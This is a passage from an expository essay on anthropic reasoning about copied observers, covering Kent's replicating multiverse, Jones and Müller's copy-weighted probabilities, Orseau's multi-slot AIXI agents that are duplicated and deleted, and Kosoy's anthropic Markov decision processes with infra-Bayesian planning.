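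Defenders of many worlds reply that critics apply a double standard, because nobody has fully explained what probability means in a single world either. Even in a single world, a fair coin can land heads fifteen times in twenty and mislead whoever tosses it. Kent answers that a single world has no other records to dismiss. A universe whose only tape has fifteen zeros and five ones matches the theory that zeros have a probability of 3/4. In the weightless multiverse, the misled inhabitants are certain to exist, and they know that others have seen something different.

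Counting the simulations makes the weightless multiverse look less troubling. After a hundred presses, more than 99% of its inhabitants have records that favor 1/2 over 1/4 and 3/4, and equal numbers of universes do receive a 0 and a 1. Kent would deny that this makes 1/2 the true weight, because the multiverse is assumed to have no weights. But an inhabitant who only wants to know the ratio of successors will probably get it right, if we can assume she is typical.

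Another of Kent's examples separates this from the question of how much she should care. In the "qualia enhancing multiverse", each press again makes one universe of each kind, but the simulators make every feeling three times as intense for the inhabitants who see a 0. Their memories become more intense too, so they don't notice. If they knew, they would have a reason to give three times the weight to the welfare of successors who see a 0. But after a hundred presses, only about 0.2% of the simulations have between 65 and 85 zeros. So a weight of 3/4 on seeing a 0 would be right for decisions about welfare, but using it to predict the number of zeros would give the wrong answer for almost all inhabitants.

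Kent calls the first kind of weight a "caring measure" and the second an "explanatory counting measure", and argues that only the second could let the inhabitants confirm a theory. In the replicating multiverse, both weights could be based on the number of simulations.

### Whether the total evidence is always the same

Price (2018), in *Probability in the Everett World*, raises a more basic difficulty. Suppose you believe that every press of the button produces at least one universe with a 0 and at least one with a 1. Whichever digit you see, you infer that someone else sees the other. You would therefore give the same description of what happened in either case, and you could have given it before the press. If you should use your total evidence, and that evidence is the same whatever you see and whatever the weights are, pressing the button can't teach you the weights.

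Neal's full non-indexical conditioning leads to the same problem. After twenty presses, every possible record is certain to exist, whether the simulators make three 0s for each 1 or equal numbers. An inhabitant who conditions only on the fact that someone has her memories can therefore never learn the ratio.

The best reply is that an inhabitant should condition on what she herself recorded, as Barlow's work suggests for the coin flips. After twenty presses, about 20% of the simulations have fifteen zeros if the ratio is three to one, and 1.5% do if it is one to one. An inhabitant who regards herself as typical should therefore multiply her odds on the three-to-one ratio by 13.7, the same factor as before.

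Price answers that this reply relies on comparing frequencies. Calling yourself typical means saying that most people's evidence resembles yours, but leading defenders of the many-worlds interpretation hold that no one can count its branches, even approximately. That is a serious problem for them, but not for the replicating multiverse, where the simulators could print an exact list of all the tapes.

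Greaves called the policy of considering only whether a result occurs somewhere "Naive Conditionalization", and regarded its consequences as absurd. Suppose a measurement has five possible results, each with a probability of 1/5 on a one-world theory. On the many-worlds interpretation, each result is certain to occur in some branch. Under this policy, any result you see therefore multiplies the odds on many worlds by five, and ten such measurements multiply them by nearly ten million.

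Price tentatively accepts the policy and sees the absurdity as a fault in the many-worlds interpretation. Price compares it to an experiment in which some subjects wake on one randomly chosen day out of five and others wake on all five, with no memory of earlier wakings. A subject who wakes and learns it is Thursday seems right to favor being in the second group by 5 to 1. But she could have reached those odds before learning the day, since any day would have given the same answer. The shift depends on how many times each group wakes, as it would under SIA. Price adds that automatic support for many worlds does not show which weights are correct.

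Some philosophers and physicists try to give the weights a meaning that doesn't depend on counting branches. *Everett's Missing Postulate and the Born Rule* (Arve 2020) adds a postulate that the weight measures how much of a physical system is present in a given place or state. Kent had already argued against simply postulating that a theory's weights determine whose observations count. Alice could similarly propose a theory on which only people who agree with her are important, then treat their agreement as confirmation. Arve's postulate is less arbitrary than Alice's because it concerns physical presence, but it still takes a further argument to get from "more of the system is there" to "I should expect to find myself there".

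The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz suggests comparing branches to isolated islands with different regularities. A theory could be true of our island but false of the universe, and we would still want to know it. On this view, an inhabitant of the weightless multiverse who has seen 75 zeros in a hundred presses has correctly described her own island. But if she presses the button again, she will have one successor who sees a 0 and one who sees a 1, as everyone else does. Her theory fits her past but gives her no advantage in predicting what her successors will see.

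### Chances and copies together

Kent's simulators always produce every outcome, while in Slepnev's game chance decides whether the copying happens. *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations*, by Caroline Jones and Markus Müller, gives a formula for cases that involve both chance and copying.

In their thought experiment, someone copies two people, Freya and Wigner, into many identical laboratories and tosses a fair coin in each. If the coin lands heads, that laboratory's Freya is duplicated again, but its Wigner is not. With a thousand laboratories, about 500 coins land heads, so there are about 1,000 Freyas in heads laboratories and 500 in tails laboratories. A Freya who considers herself equally likely to be any of them should give tails a probability of 1/3. A Wigner who reasons the same way should say 1/2, because there are about 500 Wigners in each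 group of laboratories.

Suppose each of them can buy a ticket for 66 cents that pays $1 if their coin landed heads. If every Freya buys one, the thousand winners gain 34 cents each and the 500 losers lose 66 cents each, for a combined profit of $10. If every Wigner buys one, their combined loss is $160.

For the general case, let outcome i have probability pᵢ and lead to mᵢ copies. In a large number L of laboratories, the outcome occurs about L × pᵢ times, so about L × pᵢ × mᵢ copies see it. Dividing by the total number of copies gives

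share of copies who see outcome i = pᵢmᵢ ÷ (the sum of p × m over all outcomes)

In Slepnev's game, this is (1/11 × 100) ÷ (1/11 × 100 + 10/11 × 1), or 10/11, as under SIA.

The formula describes what happens across many laboratories. To apply it to a single one, Jones and Müller assume that Freya's expectations shouldn't change if someone tells her, before the toss, which laboratory she is in. She should then say 1/3 there too, whether or not other laboratories exist. Oddly, if there is just one laboratory and heads leads to 99 Freyas instead of two, Freya should give tails a probability of 1%, while Wigner, who knows the same things she does and is waiting for the same coin, should say 50%. Jones and Müller prove that three ideas can't all be true: the principle of indifference, the assumption about irrelevant information, and the idea that Wigner should share the confident opinion of someone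 with the same knowledge and the same theory.

A follower of SSA could reject the step to a single laboratory, because SSA treats knowing that you are in laboratory 7 of a thousand differently from being in the only laboratory. With a thousand laboratories, SSA also gives tails a probability of about 1/3 in the original version, because in nearly every likely world about half the coins land heads, and most Freyas there see heads. With only one laboratory in existence, SSA gives 1/2.

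Even with many laboratories, turning a share of copies into a probability for one of them requires an extra assumption. In another of Jones and Müller's experiments, someone duplicates Freya while she sleeps, and one copy wakes in a blue room and the other in a green one. If Freya had beforehand given herself a 90% probability of seeing green, no outside observer could show that she was wrong, because both rooms have a Freya in them. Kent likewise finds it hard to define the "chance of finding oneself" in a particular simulation, but accepts that counting the simulations is a natural way to compare them.

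The formula also implies a limit on what a copy can learn from its own record. Suppose Freya goes through many rounds, each of her copies has its own coin in every round, and heads always leads to three copies while tails leads to one. If the coins are fair, most copies will remember heads about 75% of the time. The same is true if nobody makes extra copies and the coins land heads with probability 3/4. The share depends on each outcome's probability multiplied by the number of copies it produces, so a copy can't separate the two using its record alone. To infer the number of copies, Freya needs to know from some other source that the coins are fair. An operator who watched all the coins could distinguish the cases, because about half the coins would land heads in the first and about three quarters in the second.

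### Multiplying every number by ten

Kent's inhabitants don't have this problem if they know that every press produces all the outcomes. They can then use their tapes to compare different ratios. If the simulators made thirty universes with a 0 for each universe with a 1, most inhabitants would record about 97% zeros and would soon rule out a ratio of three to one.

The ratio has to be reasonably stable. In another of Kent's examples, the simulators choose new numbers of successors at every press, as the whim takes them. If they switched unpredictably between three to one and one to one, using each half the time in every branch, most inhabitants would record about 62.5% zeros. They could learn this average, but not which presses had the higher ratio. (The simulators' choices don't depend on anything the inhabitants do. If an agent's own actions affected how many successors it had, different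 policies would leave different numbers of copies to remember them.)

In a variant of the original replicating multiverse, each press makes thirty universes with a 0 and ten with a 1. After twenty presses, the original contains about a trillion simulations and the variant about 10³². In both, 20% of the tapes have fifteen zeros, and every other record also has the same share in each. The extra factor of ten appears in the top and bottom of the formula and cancels out.

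A typical inhabitant's tape therefore can't change her odds between the two hypotheses, just as the temperatures in the hall couldn't. A million presses would make her almost certain that the ratio is three to one. Her successors' records depend on that ratio, so she can also predict what most of them will see, but she still won't know whether the next press will give her four successors or forty.

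SIA does favor the larger multiverse, by a factor that grows tenfold with each press and reaches 10²⁰ after twenty. But the factor is the same whether the tape has twenty zeros or none, and whether or not anyone has looked at it.

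## A universal learning agent that can be copied and deleted

In Slepnev's and Kent's games, every player leaves at least one successor who remembers the whole game. If someone also deletes copies, some memories disappear, and the remaining copies may have a one-sided record of what happened. The computer scientist Laurent Orseau worked out how AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learner that stands outside its world, would behave in this situation.

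AIXI's hypotheses are all the environments that a computer program could produce. An environment's prior probability halves with each extra bit in the shortest program for it, so one that takes ten more bits starts out about a thousand times less probable. AIXI updates these probabilities by Bayes's theorem and plans for the highest expected total reward. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that AIXI needs no separate rule about when to explore, because it tries unfamiliar actions whenever it expects the information to increase its total reward. No other agent gets more reward on average across all these environments, weighted by their priors, though another agent may do better in a particular one. No computer can run AIXI exactly, so theorists use it as an upper limit on what a learning agent could achieve.

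AIXI cannot appear in any of its own hypotheses, because no program can compute it. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) point out that AIXI is also defined on the assumption that nothing in the environment can overwrite how it chooses actions. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, an interview published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau asks how we could identify an AI as a single entity once it has duplicated itself and spread over many machines. Orseau and Mark Ring had already proposed a model in which the agent is only a string of bits inside the environment's computation. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this model is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

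### Slots

Orseau's next model, the multi-slot framework, assumes more. It appeared in two papers in the conference proceedings *Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel, Orseau and Snaider, 2014). A *slot* is a place that can hold one agent, like a machine in the hall. At each step, the agent in every occupied slot chooses an action. The environment then copies agents into other slots or deletes them, and gives an observation to each agent that remains. The agents don't know their slot numbers, and nobody tells them about the copying. They also can't affect one another. Orseau adds this restriction because nobody had worked out how universal agents should reason about each other.

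An ordinary AIXI maximizes its future rewards, which are unambiguous when there is only one agent. Once the environment makes copies, "its future rewards" needs a definition, and Orseau lists many that are mathematically acceptable. An agent could count the rewards of all its copies, of the first copy only, or of whichever agent occupies slot 1. It could even count the reward in slot 2 at step 2, slot 3 at step 3, slot 5 at step 4, and so on through the prime numbers.

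Two of these definitions matter most here. A *copy-centered* agent counts the rewards of all its direct copies and divides the weight equally among them each time it is copied. If every copy had full weight, the copies might multiply faster than the agent discounts later rewards, and every plan could then have infinite value. Orseau calls the choice of equal weights arbitrary. A *slot-centered* agent counts only the rewards that arrive in one slot, which Orseau compares to a bank account whose owner doesn't care about the balance of any other account.

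Each kind of agent has an informed version, which knows the rules of its environment, and a learning version, which starts with the kind of prior AIXI uses.

### The price of a deleted copy

Orseau first considers a case where only one agent ever exists at a time. At each step, the agent can stay in its slot for a reward of R′ or let the environment move it to the next slot for a reward of R. The informed copy-centered agent moves if R is greater than R′. The informed slot-centered agent stays as long as R′ is greater than zero, because it values only rewards received in its own slot.

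In the second environment, the agent receives R′ for staying still, but the alternative is copying. One copy appears in the next slot and receives R, while the other remains in the old slot, receives nothing, and disappears at the following step.

Let γ be the discount factor, the value today of one unit of reward at the next step. If the informed copy-centered agent never copies itself, its future is worth

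R′ + γR′ + γ²R′ + … = R′ ÷ (1 − γ)

If it copies itself at every opportunity, half the weight goes to a copy with no reward and no future. The other half goes to a copy that receives R and then faces the same choice. The value V of this plan therefore satisfies

V = ½ × (R + γV) + ½ × 0

which gives V = R ÷ (2 − γ). Copying is better only if

R > R′ × (2 − γ) ÷ (1 − γ)

When γ is 0.9, R must be more than 11 times R′, and when γ is 0.99, more than 101 times. An agent that cares more about the future needs a larger R, because deleting one copy removes half the weight of that future. It would need the same R to accept a coin toss that paid R on heads and killed it on tails.

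This high threshold depends on the equal weights. If the agent added up its copies' rewards instead of averaging them, the doomed copy would not change the total, so the agent would copy itself whenever R was greater than R′. The total would be finite here because there are never more than two copies at a time. The averaging and summing agents both know exactly how many copies the environment makes and deletes, and they differ only in how they value them.

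The informed slot-centered agent refuses to be copied, however large the reward offered, because after copying its slot receives no reward and then contains no agent. Ordinary AIXI, which has to learn the environment, accepts almost any improvement. The table compares the three agents for γ = 0.9 and R′ > 0.

| Agent | Accepts a simple move | Accepts copying and deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Informed, copy-centered | if R > R′ | if R > 11R′ |
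| Informed, slot-centered | never | never |
| AIXI | if R > R′ | if R > R′ |

The last row slightly simplifies Orseau's theorem. For any margin, however small, some history leads AIXI to choose the larger reward whenever R and R′ differ by more than that margin.

### What the surviving copy remembers

AIXI behaves the same way in both environments because the survivor's record looks the same in both. Suppose an agent copies itself twenty times, with R at $2 and R′ at $1. The surviving copy remembers twenty payments of $2. Twenty other copies received nothing, and each had one step to notice the missing payment before the environment deleted it along with the only record of that payment's absence. The survivor has no such record because it had already separated from each of these copies when the payment failed to arrive.

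The survivor's history therefore fits a very simple hypothesis, a device that pays $2 for one action and $1 for the other. Orseau's proof divides AIXI's hypotheses into a first group, whose predictions will match this device's whatever the agent does next, and a second group, whose predictions could differ. A well-chosen history rules out the most probable hypothesis in the second group, then the next most probable, and so on. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the margin in the theorem is the ratio of the second group's weight to the first group's, divided by 1 − γ. If that ratio is 1 to 10,000 and γ is 0.9, the margin is 0.001.

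An operator who checked only the survivor's forecasts would find no mistakes, because each time the agent copied itself, it expected $2 and the survivor received $2. If she also interviewed the doomed copies, she would find that the same forecast had failed for half of the agents that made the forecast. AIXI has learned to predict the survivor's observations, but it has learned nothing about the twenty deleted copies. Orseau calls this a kind of anthropic effect, since the agent we ask is always the one that survived.

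Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove a similar result for agents that may die and have no copies. They define death as the end of the agent's observations. Suppose two hypotheses differ only in that one gives a 1% chance of death at each step and the other gives none. Each step the agent survives multiplies the odds on the dangerous hypothesis by 0.99, so after 500 steps they have fallen by a factor of about 150. Only the agent's death could raise those odds, and the agent can't update after it dies. AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying therefore tends to zero, whatever the real risk.

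However, survival is ordinary evidence in that case. Fewer than 1% of agents facing the real risk would last 500 steps, and an outsider who watched one survive would reach the same odds as the agent itself. In Orseau's environment, some agent always survives the copying, so an outsider who heard only that some agent had collected twenty payments would learn nothing about whether copying had occurred.

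AIXI can't make this distinction, because each of its hypotheses produces a single stream of observations. Its closest approximation to "the environment makes two copies and deletes one" is "there is a 50% chance that I will receive nothing and then die". Twenty payments in a row make that hypothesis about a million times less probable relative to the simple device, even if the environment did make and delete twenty copies.

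An agent that avoids a risk doesn't learn about it. Martin and colleagues describe an environment in which one action is always safe and the other is jumping off a cliff. If AIXI never jumps, the odds it assigns to jumping being fatal rather than harmless never change. Similarly, an agent that always declines to copy itself gets no evidence about what copying would do.

Valuing its copies would not be enough to make a learning agent cautious. Orseau expects the learning version of the copy-centered agent to behave much like AIXI if it considers every computable environment, because none of its observations show that a second copy exists. Orseau therefore restricts the agent to hypotheses with copying and delayed deletion, which differ only in the slots they use. The agent then provably makes the same choices as the informed one and requires more than 11 times R′. Its observations are the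 same as before, so its caution comes entirely from the hypotheses it started with.

### A thousand mornings in the blue room

In *The Multi-Slot Framework*, a talk about the two papers, Orseau (2014) asks whether you would agree to be put in a similar position. Tonight you would fall asleep in a gray room, and an automatic process would duplicate you, then move the copy on the left to a blue room and the copy on the right to a red one. In the morning, the person in the blue room would receive $100,000 and the person in the red room would die painlessly.

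Suppose that someone has already forced you to go through it on a thousand nights, without paying you, and that you have woken in the blue room every time. Anyone left to consider the offer would remember waking only in the blue room, because the thousand people in the red room died there. Even so, those memories may make you feel less afraid.

You then hear that tomorrow night the left copy will go to the red room and the right copy to the blue one. You should refuse if your thousand mornings have persuaded you that you are always the left copy, and accept if they have persuaded you that you always wake in the blue room. Your memories support both conclusions equally, because until now the left copy has always gone to the blue room. If you accept, the right copy will wake in the blue room remembering 1,001 blue mornings.

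Orseau connects this story with a theorem about habit in a learning slot-centered agent that cares only about slot 1. The agent knows that copying produces one copy that survives and one that doesn't, but not which slot each will occupy. Staying and copying give the same reward. If someone forces the agent for long enough to follow a fixed routine, such as always copying or never copying, and then lets it choose, it continues the routine forever.

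The agent can ignore any hypothesis on which it has already left slot 1 when it plans, because nothing it does there can earn a reward it cares about. On some of the remaining hypotheses, the routine will keep it in slot 1 forever. On others, the routine will eventually remove it, but these lose weight as the routine continues. There is also a hypothesis, with a weight of, say, 0.001, on which the routine is safe and any departure from it sends the agent to slot 2. Once the hypotheses on which the routine will remove it have a combined weight below 0.001, the agent has more to lose than to gain by changing its behavior. The proof relies on equal rewards, and a large enough reward for breaking the routine might outweigh this risk.

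In the environment Orseau describes, the surviving copy moves to a new slot with each copying. After a thousand forced copyings, the survivor is in slot 1,001, and slot 1 has been empty almost from the beginning. The agent still plans as if it had never moved. Orseau writes that it "believes (or hopes)" that it has always been in its own slot. "Hopes" seems more accurate, since the agent has no evidence about its slot and ignores the other possibilities only because they are worthless to it.

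### An environment that no history rules out

Orseau also constructs an environment with far more copying. At each step, it duplicates every agent, shows a 0 to one copy and a 1 to the other, and deletes none. After twenty steps there are 1,048,576 agents, and every possible series of twenty digits belongs to exactly one of them. So for any computer program that answers an agent's actions with binary digits, one of these agents has had the same experience it would have had with that program. One agent's history, for instance, looks just like a game of chess against a competent opponent, with the moves written in binary.

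As with Kent's paper tapes, an agent that asks only whether someone has its history can never find evidence against this environment. Orseau accordingly finds that the environment's weight stays constant at every step. SIA gives the same answer, because having a million times as many observers cancels the one in a million chance that any given observer sees this series. Under SSA, with only the copies in the reference class, each digit halves the odds on this environment relative to one that predicted the digit correctly, so twenty digits are strong evidence against a million copies.

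AIXI's choices don't depend on how many copies of it exist. In the duplicating environment, one copy sees a 0 and the other a 1 whatever the agent does, so the hypothesis that it is in this environment gives it no reason to prefer one action to another. An agent that seems to be playing chess will choose the same moves whether or not it suspects that a million copies of it have seen something else.

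## A population of robots that multiply at different rates

In Orseau's duplicating environment, every agent split in two at each step, whatever it saw or did. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a model in which some agents multiply faster than others and an agent's actions affect how fast it multiplies. In this model, the agents' memories carry some information about the copying, though not about the total number of copies.

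Kosoy's proposal responds to a puzzle in Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Anthropic Trilemma*. The essay is about what a conscious program should expect to see next if someone is about to copy it. Freya might have wondered in a similar way which color her room would be.

Reinforcement learning usually describes an environment as a Markov decision process. This has a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state. In Kosoy's *anthropic Markov decision process*, the agents are robots, and the transition rule returns a collection of successors instead of a single next state. It has the form

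T: A × S → Δ(ℕ^S)

where A is the set of actions, S is the set of states, and ℕ^S is the set of all lists that give a number of robots for each state. The Δ means that the rule may pick one of these lists at random. Each successor remembers all the states and actions in its past. Kosoy judges a way of acting by the expected reward of a robot picked at random from the population at a late step, counting only the rewards in that robot's own history.

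*Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Branching Markov Decision Processes* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2021) studies a similar model in which entities of various types spawn others. An outside controller chooses the actions, and the payoff comes from the whole collection of entities. But Kosoy's robots can learn only from their own memories.

### A share that keeps changing

Kosoy's simplest example has two states, s0 and s1, and only one action, so the robots have no choices. A robot in s0 moves to s1. A robot in s1 leaves two successors, one in s0 and one in s1. The population starts with one robot in s0. In the table, each robot's memory is a string of digits, so 011 stands for s0, s1, s1.

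| Step | Memories of the robots | Share whose memory begins 011 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 01 | – |
| 2 | 010, 011 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 0101, 0110, 0111 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 01010, 01011, 01101, 01110, 01111 | 3/5 |

At step 5 there are eight robots, and the share is 5/8. At step 6 there are thirteen, and it is 8/13.

An ordinary hypothesis can't fit all of these steps. It gives one probability to the event that a robot's first three states are 011, and later states can't change that probability. But it would have to be 1/2 to match what a randomly chosen robot remembers at step 2, and 2/3 to match what one remembers at step 3.

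The share changes because the two robots at step 2 don't multiply equally fast. The one in s1 splits immediately, while the one in s0 first takes a step to return to s1. At step 3, the robot with memory 011 therefore has two successors and the other has one. At step 4, they have three and two.

The same thing happens to every memory of leaving s1. Of the robots that remember being in s1 one step ago, half are in s1 now. Of those that were in s1 two steps ago, two thirds went to s1 next, and of those that were there three steps ago, three fifths did. Kosoy worried that if probabilities keep shifting like this, the world might always seem too complicated for a robot to have learned yet. In this example they settle quickly. Of the robots that were in s1 ten steps ago, the share that went to s1 next is 89/144, or about 0.618, and it hardly changes for memories further back.

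### Where the share settles

We can calculate this limit from the number of descendants that each kind of robot has in the long run. Let λ be the factor by which the population eventually grows at each step, and let η₀ and η₁ be the relative numbers of late descendants of a robot in s0 and a robot in s1. A robot in s0 turns into a robot in s1, which takes one step, and a robot in s1 turns into one of each. So

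λη₀ = η₁

λη₁ = η₀ + η₁

Setting η₀ to 1 makes η₁ equal to λ, and the second equation becomes λ² = λ + 1. Its positive solution is λ = 1.618, the golden ratio. A robot in s1 therefore has 1.618 times as many late descendants as a robot in s0. When a robot in s1 splits, the share of its late descendants that come from the successor in s1 is

1.618 ÷ (1 + 1.618) = 0.618

For a larger number of states, we can put the expected numbers of successors in a grid, or matrix, M, where M(s, t) is the expected number of robots in state t that one robot in state s leaves. The values η form an eigenvector of M, which means that multiplying them by the matrix changes them all by the same factor, λ. The Perron-Frobenius theorem applies to a matrix with no negative entries, if a robot in any state can eventually have descendants in any other. It guarantees that exactly one eigenvector has only positive entries,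 apart from its scale, and that its λ is the growth factor we need. The chance that a typical late robot remembers going from s to t is then

M(s, t) × η(t) ÷ (the sum of M × η over all next states)

Kosoy calls the result a subjective transition rule because it describes how the world seems to have behaved from an average robot's point of view.

Mathematicians who study family trees have proved closely related results. In *Supercritical multitype branching processes*, Georgii and Baake study growing populations in which individuals of several types live for random lengths of time and then leave offspring. They prove that, for almost every individual alive at a late time, the share of time its line of ancestors spent in each type is close to the type's share of the population multiplied by η, after rescaling. They interpret η as the type's long-term fertility. *Critical multitype branching*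 (2025) also notes that the main eigenvalue and its eigenvectors determine how growing populations behave in the long term, forward and backward in time.

In the two-state example, about 62% of the robots are in s1 at any late step. But almost every late robot remembers having been in s1 about 72% of the time, because ancestors in s1 left more descendants than ancestors in s0.

Kosoy first gave this example to show why an ordinary hypothesis might fail, but later found one that works. In that hypothesis, a robot in s1 goes next to s1 with probability 0.618 and to s0 otherwise. The hypothesis is wrong about a robot's last few steps, but those make up a tiny part of a long memory. More generally, Kosoy argues that an ordinary hypothesis can describe the average late robot's history whenever there are finitely many states and only one action.

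However, 0.618 isn't the right forecast for every purpose. If a robot in s1 bets on its next state and the bet pays out immediately, one of its two successors wins and the other loses, so even odds are fair. If the bet pays out a hundred steps later, to all the robot's descendants, about 62% of them will remember that the next state was s1.

### Ten times as many robots

Suppose every robot leaves ten times as many successors. A robot in s0 now becomes ten robots in s1, and a robot in s1 becomes ten in s0 and ten in s1. Every entry in M is ten times as large, and so is the growth factor, but the ratio between η₀ and η₁ stays the same. The factor of ten therefore cancels out of the formula, as it did for Kent's paper tapes.

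In this example, the two populations have the same shares at every step as well as in the limit. Each memory belongs to ten times as many robots in the larger population at step 1, a hundred times as many at step 2, and so on, so the share of robots whose memories begin 011 is still 1/2, then 2/3, then 3/5. After twenty steps, the original population contains 10,946 robots and the larger one contains 10²⁰ times as many, but an average robot's memories are the same in both.

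Uneven copying can change the robots' records. If the robots in s1 alone leave ten times as many successors, λ rises to about 10.9, and the typical late robot remembers s1 being followed by s1 about 92% of the time instead of 62%. A robot could soon tell which of these populations it belonged to, but only if it already knew the other rules, just as Freya needed to know that her coins were fair.

Some uneven copying can't be detected from a robot's memories. Suppose each robot tosses a fair coin to choose its next state. A robot that stays where it is leaves two successors, one that moves from s0 to s1 leaves four, and one that moves from s1 to s0 leaves one. A robot in s0 then has twice as many late descendants as a robot in s1, and the formula gives a probability of exactly 1/2 for every move. The average late robot remembers what looks like a series of fair coin tosses, just as it would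 if nobody had copied it.

A robot that goes from s0 to s1 and back has 4 × 1 = 4 successors, and a robot that stays in s0 for two steps also has 2 × 2 = 4. Every round trip of the same length multiplies the robots by the same number, so the differences in copying even out. Copying distorts the average robot's long-run memories only when some round trips produce more robots than others of the same length.

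### A probability that depends on later actions

Robots that can choose their actions face a harder problem. In another of Kosoy's examples, there are again two states but now three actions:

- Action a turns a robot in s0 into two robots in s0, and leaves a robot in s1 as it is.
- Action b turns a robot in s1 into two robots in s1, and leaves a robot in s0 as it is.
- Action c makes no copies, but sends a robot to s0 or s1 with equal probability.

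Suppose 200 robots take action c, and about 100 end up in each state. If they all take action a next, there will be about 200 robots in s0 and 100 in s1, so about two thirds will remember that c led to s0. If they all take action b instead, about one third will remember this. When the robots take c again, each one goes to a random state, so its earlier result no longer affects how fast it multiplies. The share that remembers s0 from the first c therefore stays at about two thirds if they took a, or one third if they took b.

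So a population that keeps repeating ca will remember c leading to s0 two thirds of the time, while one that keeps repeating cb will remember this one third of the time. Before their first a or b, robots in the two populations have the same memories and face the same rules. The robots' actions after the first toss therefore affect what an average late robot will remember about it.

No ordinary hypothesis allows this. In the usual models of reinforcement learning, the probability of an observation can depend on what the agent has already seen and done, but not on what it will do later. The routines don't differ until after the first toss, so an ordinary hypothesis must give s0 the same probability in both.

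Kosoy compares the situation to Newcomb's problem. As Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, an agent in that problem can take an opaque box alone or also take a transparent box containing $1,000. The opaque box contains $1 million if a reliable predictor forecast that the agent would take only that box, and is otherwise empty. The agent's choice seems to affect something that has already happened. Similarly, the robots' later actions affect how many of them remember each result, although no predictor is involved.

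A reader of Kosoy's proposal suggested a more familiar version, in which someone keeps playing a lottery and copies herself only after she wins. Suppose her chance of winning is 1 in 1,000, and she leaves 999 successors if she wins and one if she loses. If many people each play once, about half of their successors will remember winning.

It isn't clear that this is a good reason to play. Suppose a robot earns $1 whenever c sends it to s0, and must choose between the two routines. The average late robot remembers earning about 67 cents per toss under cacaca and 33 cents under cbcbcb. But an operator who watched every toss would see half of them pay $1 under either routine. Action a raises the remembered average by making more robots that remember winning, without changing the odds of the toss. Someone who cares about the average late robot should prefer a, but someone who cares about how often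 the tosses pay has no reason to. Kosoy assumes the first standard without arguing for it.

A robot can also let its action depend on its state. It doubles after every toss if it takes a whenever c leads to s0 and b whenever c leads to s1, and it never doubles if it swaps the two actions. After twenty tosses, the first policy turns one robot into 1,048,576, while the second still leaves only one. Under both policies, the average robot remembers s0 half the time, because each policy makes the same number of copies after either result. A robot that didn't know in which states a and b make copies could not learn from following either policy whether it had been doubling.

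It could learn this by experimenting. If it followed cacaca for a thousand tosses and then cbcbcb for a thousand, a typical successor would remember s0 about twice as often in the first period as in the second. If a copied robots in s1 instead, the pattern would reverse. But if every action also left ten times as many successors in every state, the factor of ten would cancel for every policy, so no such experiment would reveal it.

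### Planning for the worst case

Kosoy's remedy is *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of learning developed with Alexander Appel for agents that can't describe their world completely. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, an interview with Filan (2022), Kosoy discusses an agent that sees one bit, a 0 or a 1, each day. The bits on even days follow a pattern, but the agent has no idea what determines the bits on odd days. A Bayesian agent still has to assign probabilities to the odd-day bits, perhaps by treating them as fair coin tosses. If the odd-day bits behave in a way that none of its hypotheses allow for, the agent may fail to learn even the pattern on even days.

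An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe the pattern on even days and leave the odd days open. It is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the set contains every weighted average of its members. For each plan, the agent finds the lowest expected reward under any distribution in the set, then chooses the plan for which this value is highest. If the true distribution is in the set, the agent's expected reward is at least that value.

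This helps with the changing shares in the two-state example. Suppose a robot doesn't know at which step, from 2 onward, someone will pick a robot at random and check its memory. Whatever the step, the probability that the memory begins 011 is at least 1/2 and at most 2/3. A ticket that pays $1 if the memory begins 011 is therefore worth at least 50 cents, and a ticket that pays $1 if it begins 010 is worth at least 33 cents. These minimum values add up to 83 cents, whereas under any ordinary hypothesis the two tickets' values would add up to $1. The 17-cent gap arises because the robot has assigned no probabilities to the possible steps.

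To deal with actions, Kosoy imagines an adversary named Murphy, who tries to keep the robot's reward low. Murphy chooses a step n and guesses how the robot will act up to that step. A simulation runs the whole population, assuming the guess is right, and picks one of the robots that exist at step n. The real robot receives the observations in the picked robot's memory, one at a time. If it ever acts differently from the guess, or once step n has passed, it enters "Nirvana", an imaginary state where it receives the highest possible reward, 1, at every step.

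Murphy therefore has good reasons to guess correctly and to choose a late step. Suppose the robot plans to follow cacaca, but Murphy guesses cbcbcb to make s0 less likely. The robot's second action is a, not b, so it enters Nirvana almost immediately. Murphy does better by guessing cacaca, which gives the robot s0 two thirds of the time. If the robot plans to follow cbcbcb, Murphy guesses that, and the robot gets s0 one third of the time. If s0 is the rewarding state, the robot should choose cacaca, as Kosoy's standard requires.

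The choice of step depends on how patient the robot is. If it values each step's reward at 99% of the previous step's, stopping the simulation after ten steps would give Murphy control over only about 10% of the total value, and the other 90% would come from Nirvana. Stopping after 1,000 steps would leave only 0.004% to Nirvana. Kosoy therefore considers very patient robots and samples the population late enough that little of the value they expect comes after that step.

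### Different ways of counting

So far, every robot has had equal weight, but each robot could instead divide its weight equally among its successors, like the copies of Orseau's copy-centered agent. In the two-state example, the two robots at step 2 would then have half the weight each, and each half would stay with that robot's descendants however many there are. The memories that begin 011 would therefore have a weight of 1/2 at every step, and the probability of moving from s1 to s1 would be 0.5 instead of 0.618.

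Kosoy claims that the same learning method should also work for this way of counting, and for any other fixed way of weighting the population. The robots don't need to know which one we have chosen. Each learns from its own memories, so robots with different memories reach different conclusions. If we count every robot equally, most of them estimate a probability close to 0.618, but if we divide the weights, most of the weight belongs to robots that estimate a probability close to 0.5. Kosoy compares ways of counting to frames of reference in physics, and holds that an agent can be rational in all of them at once.

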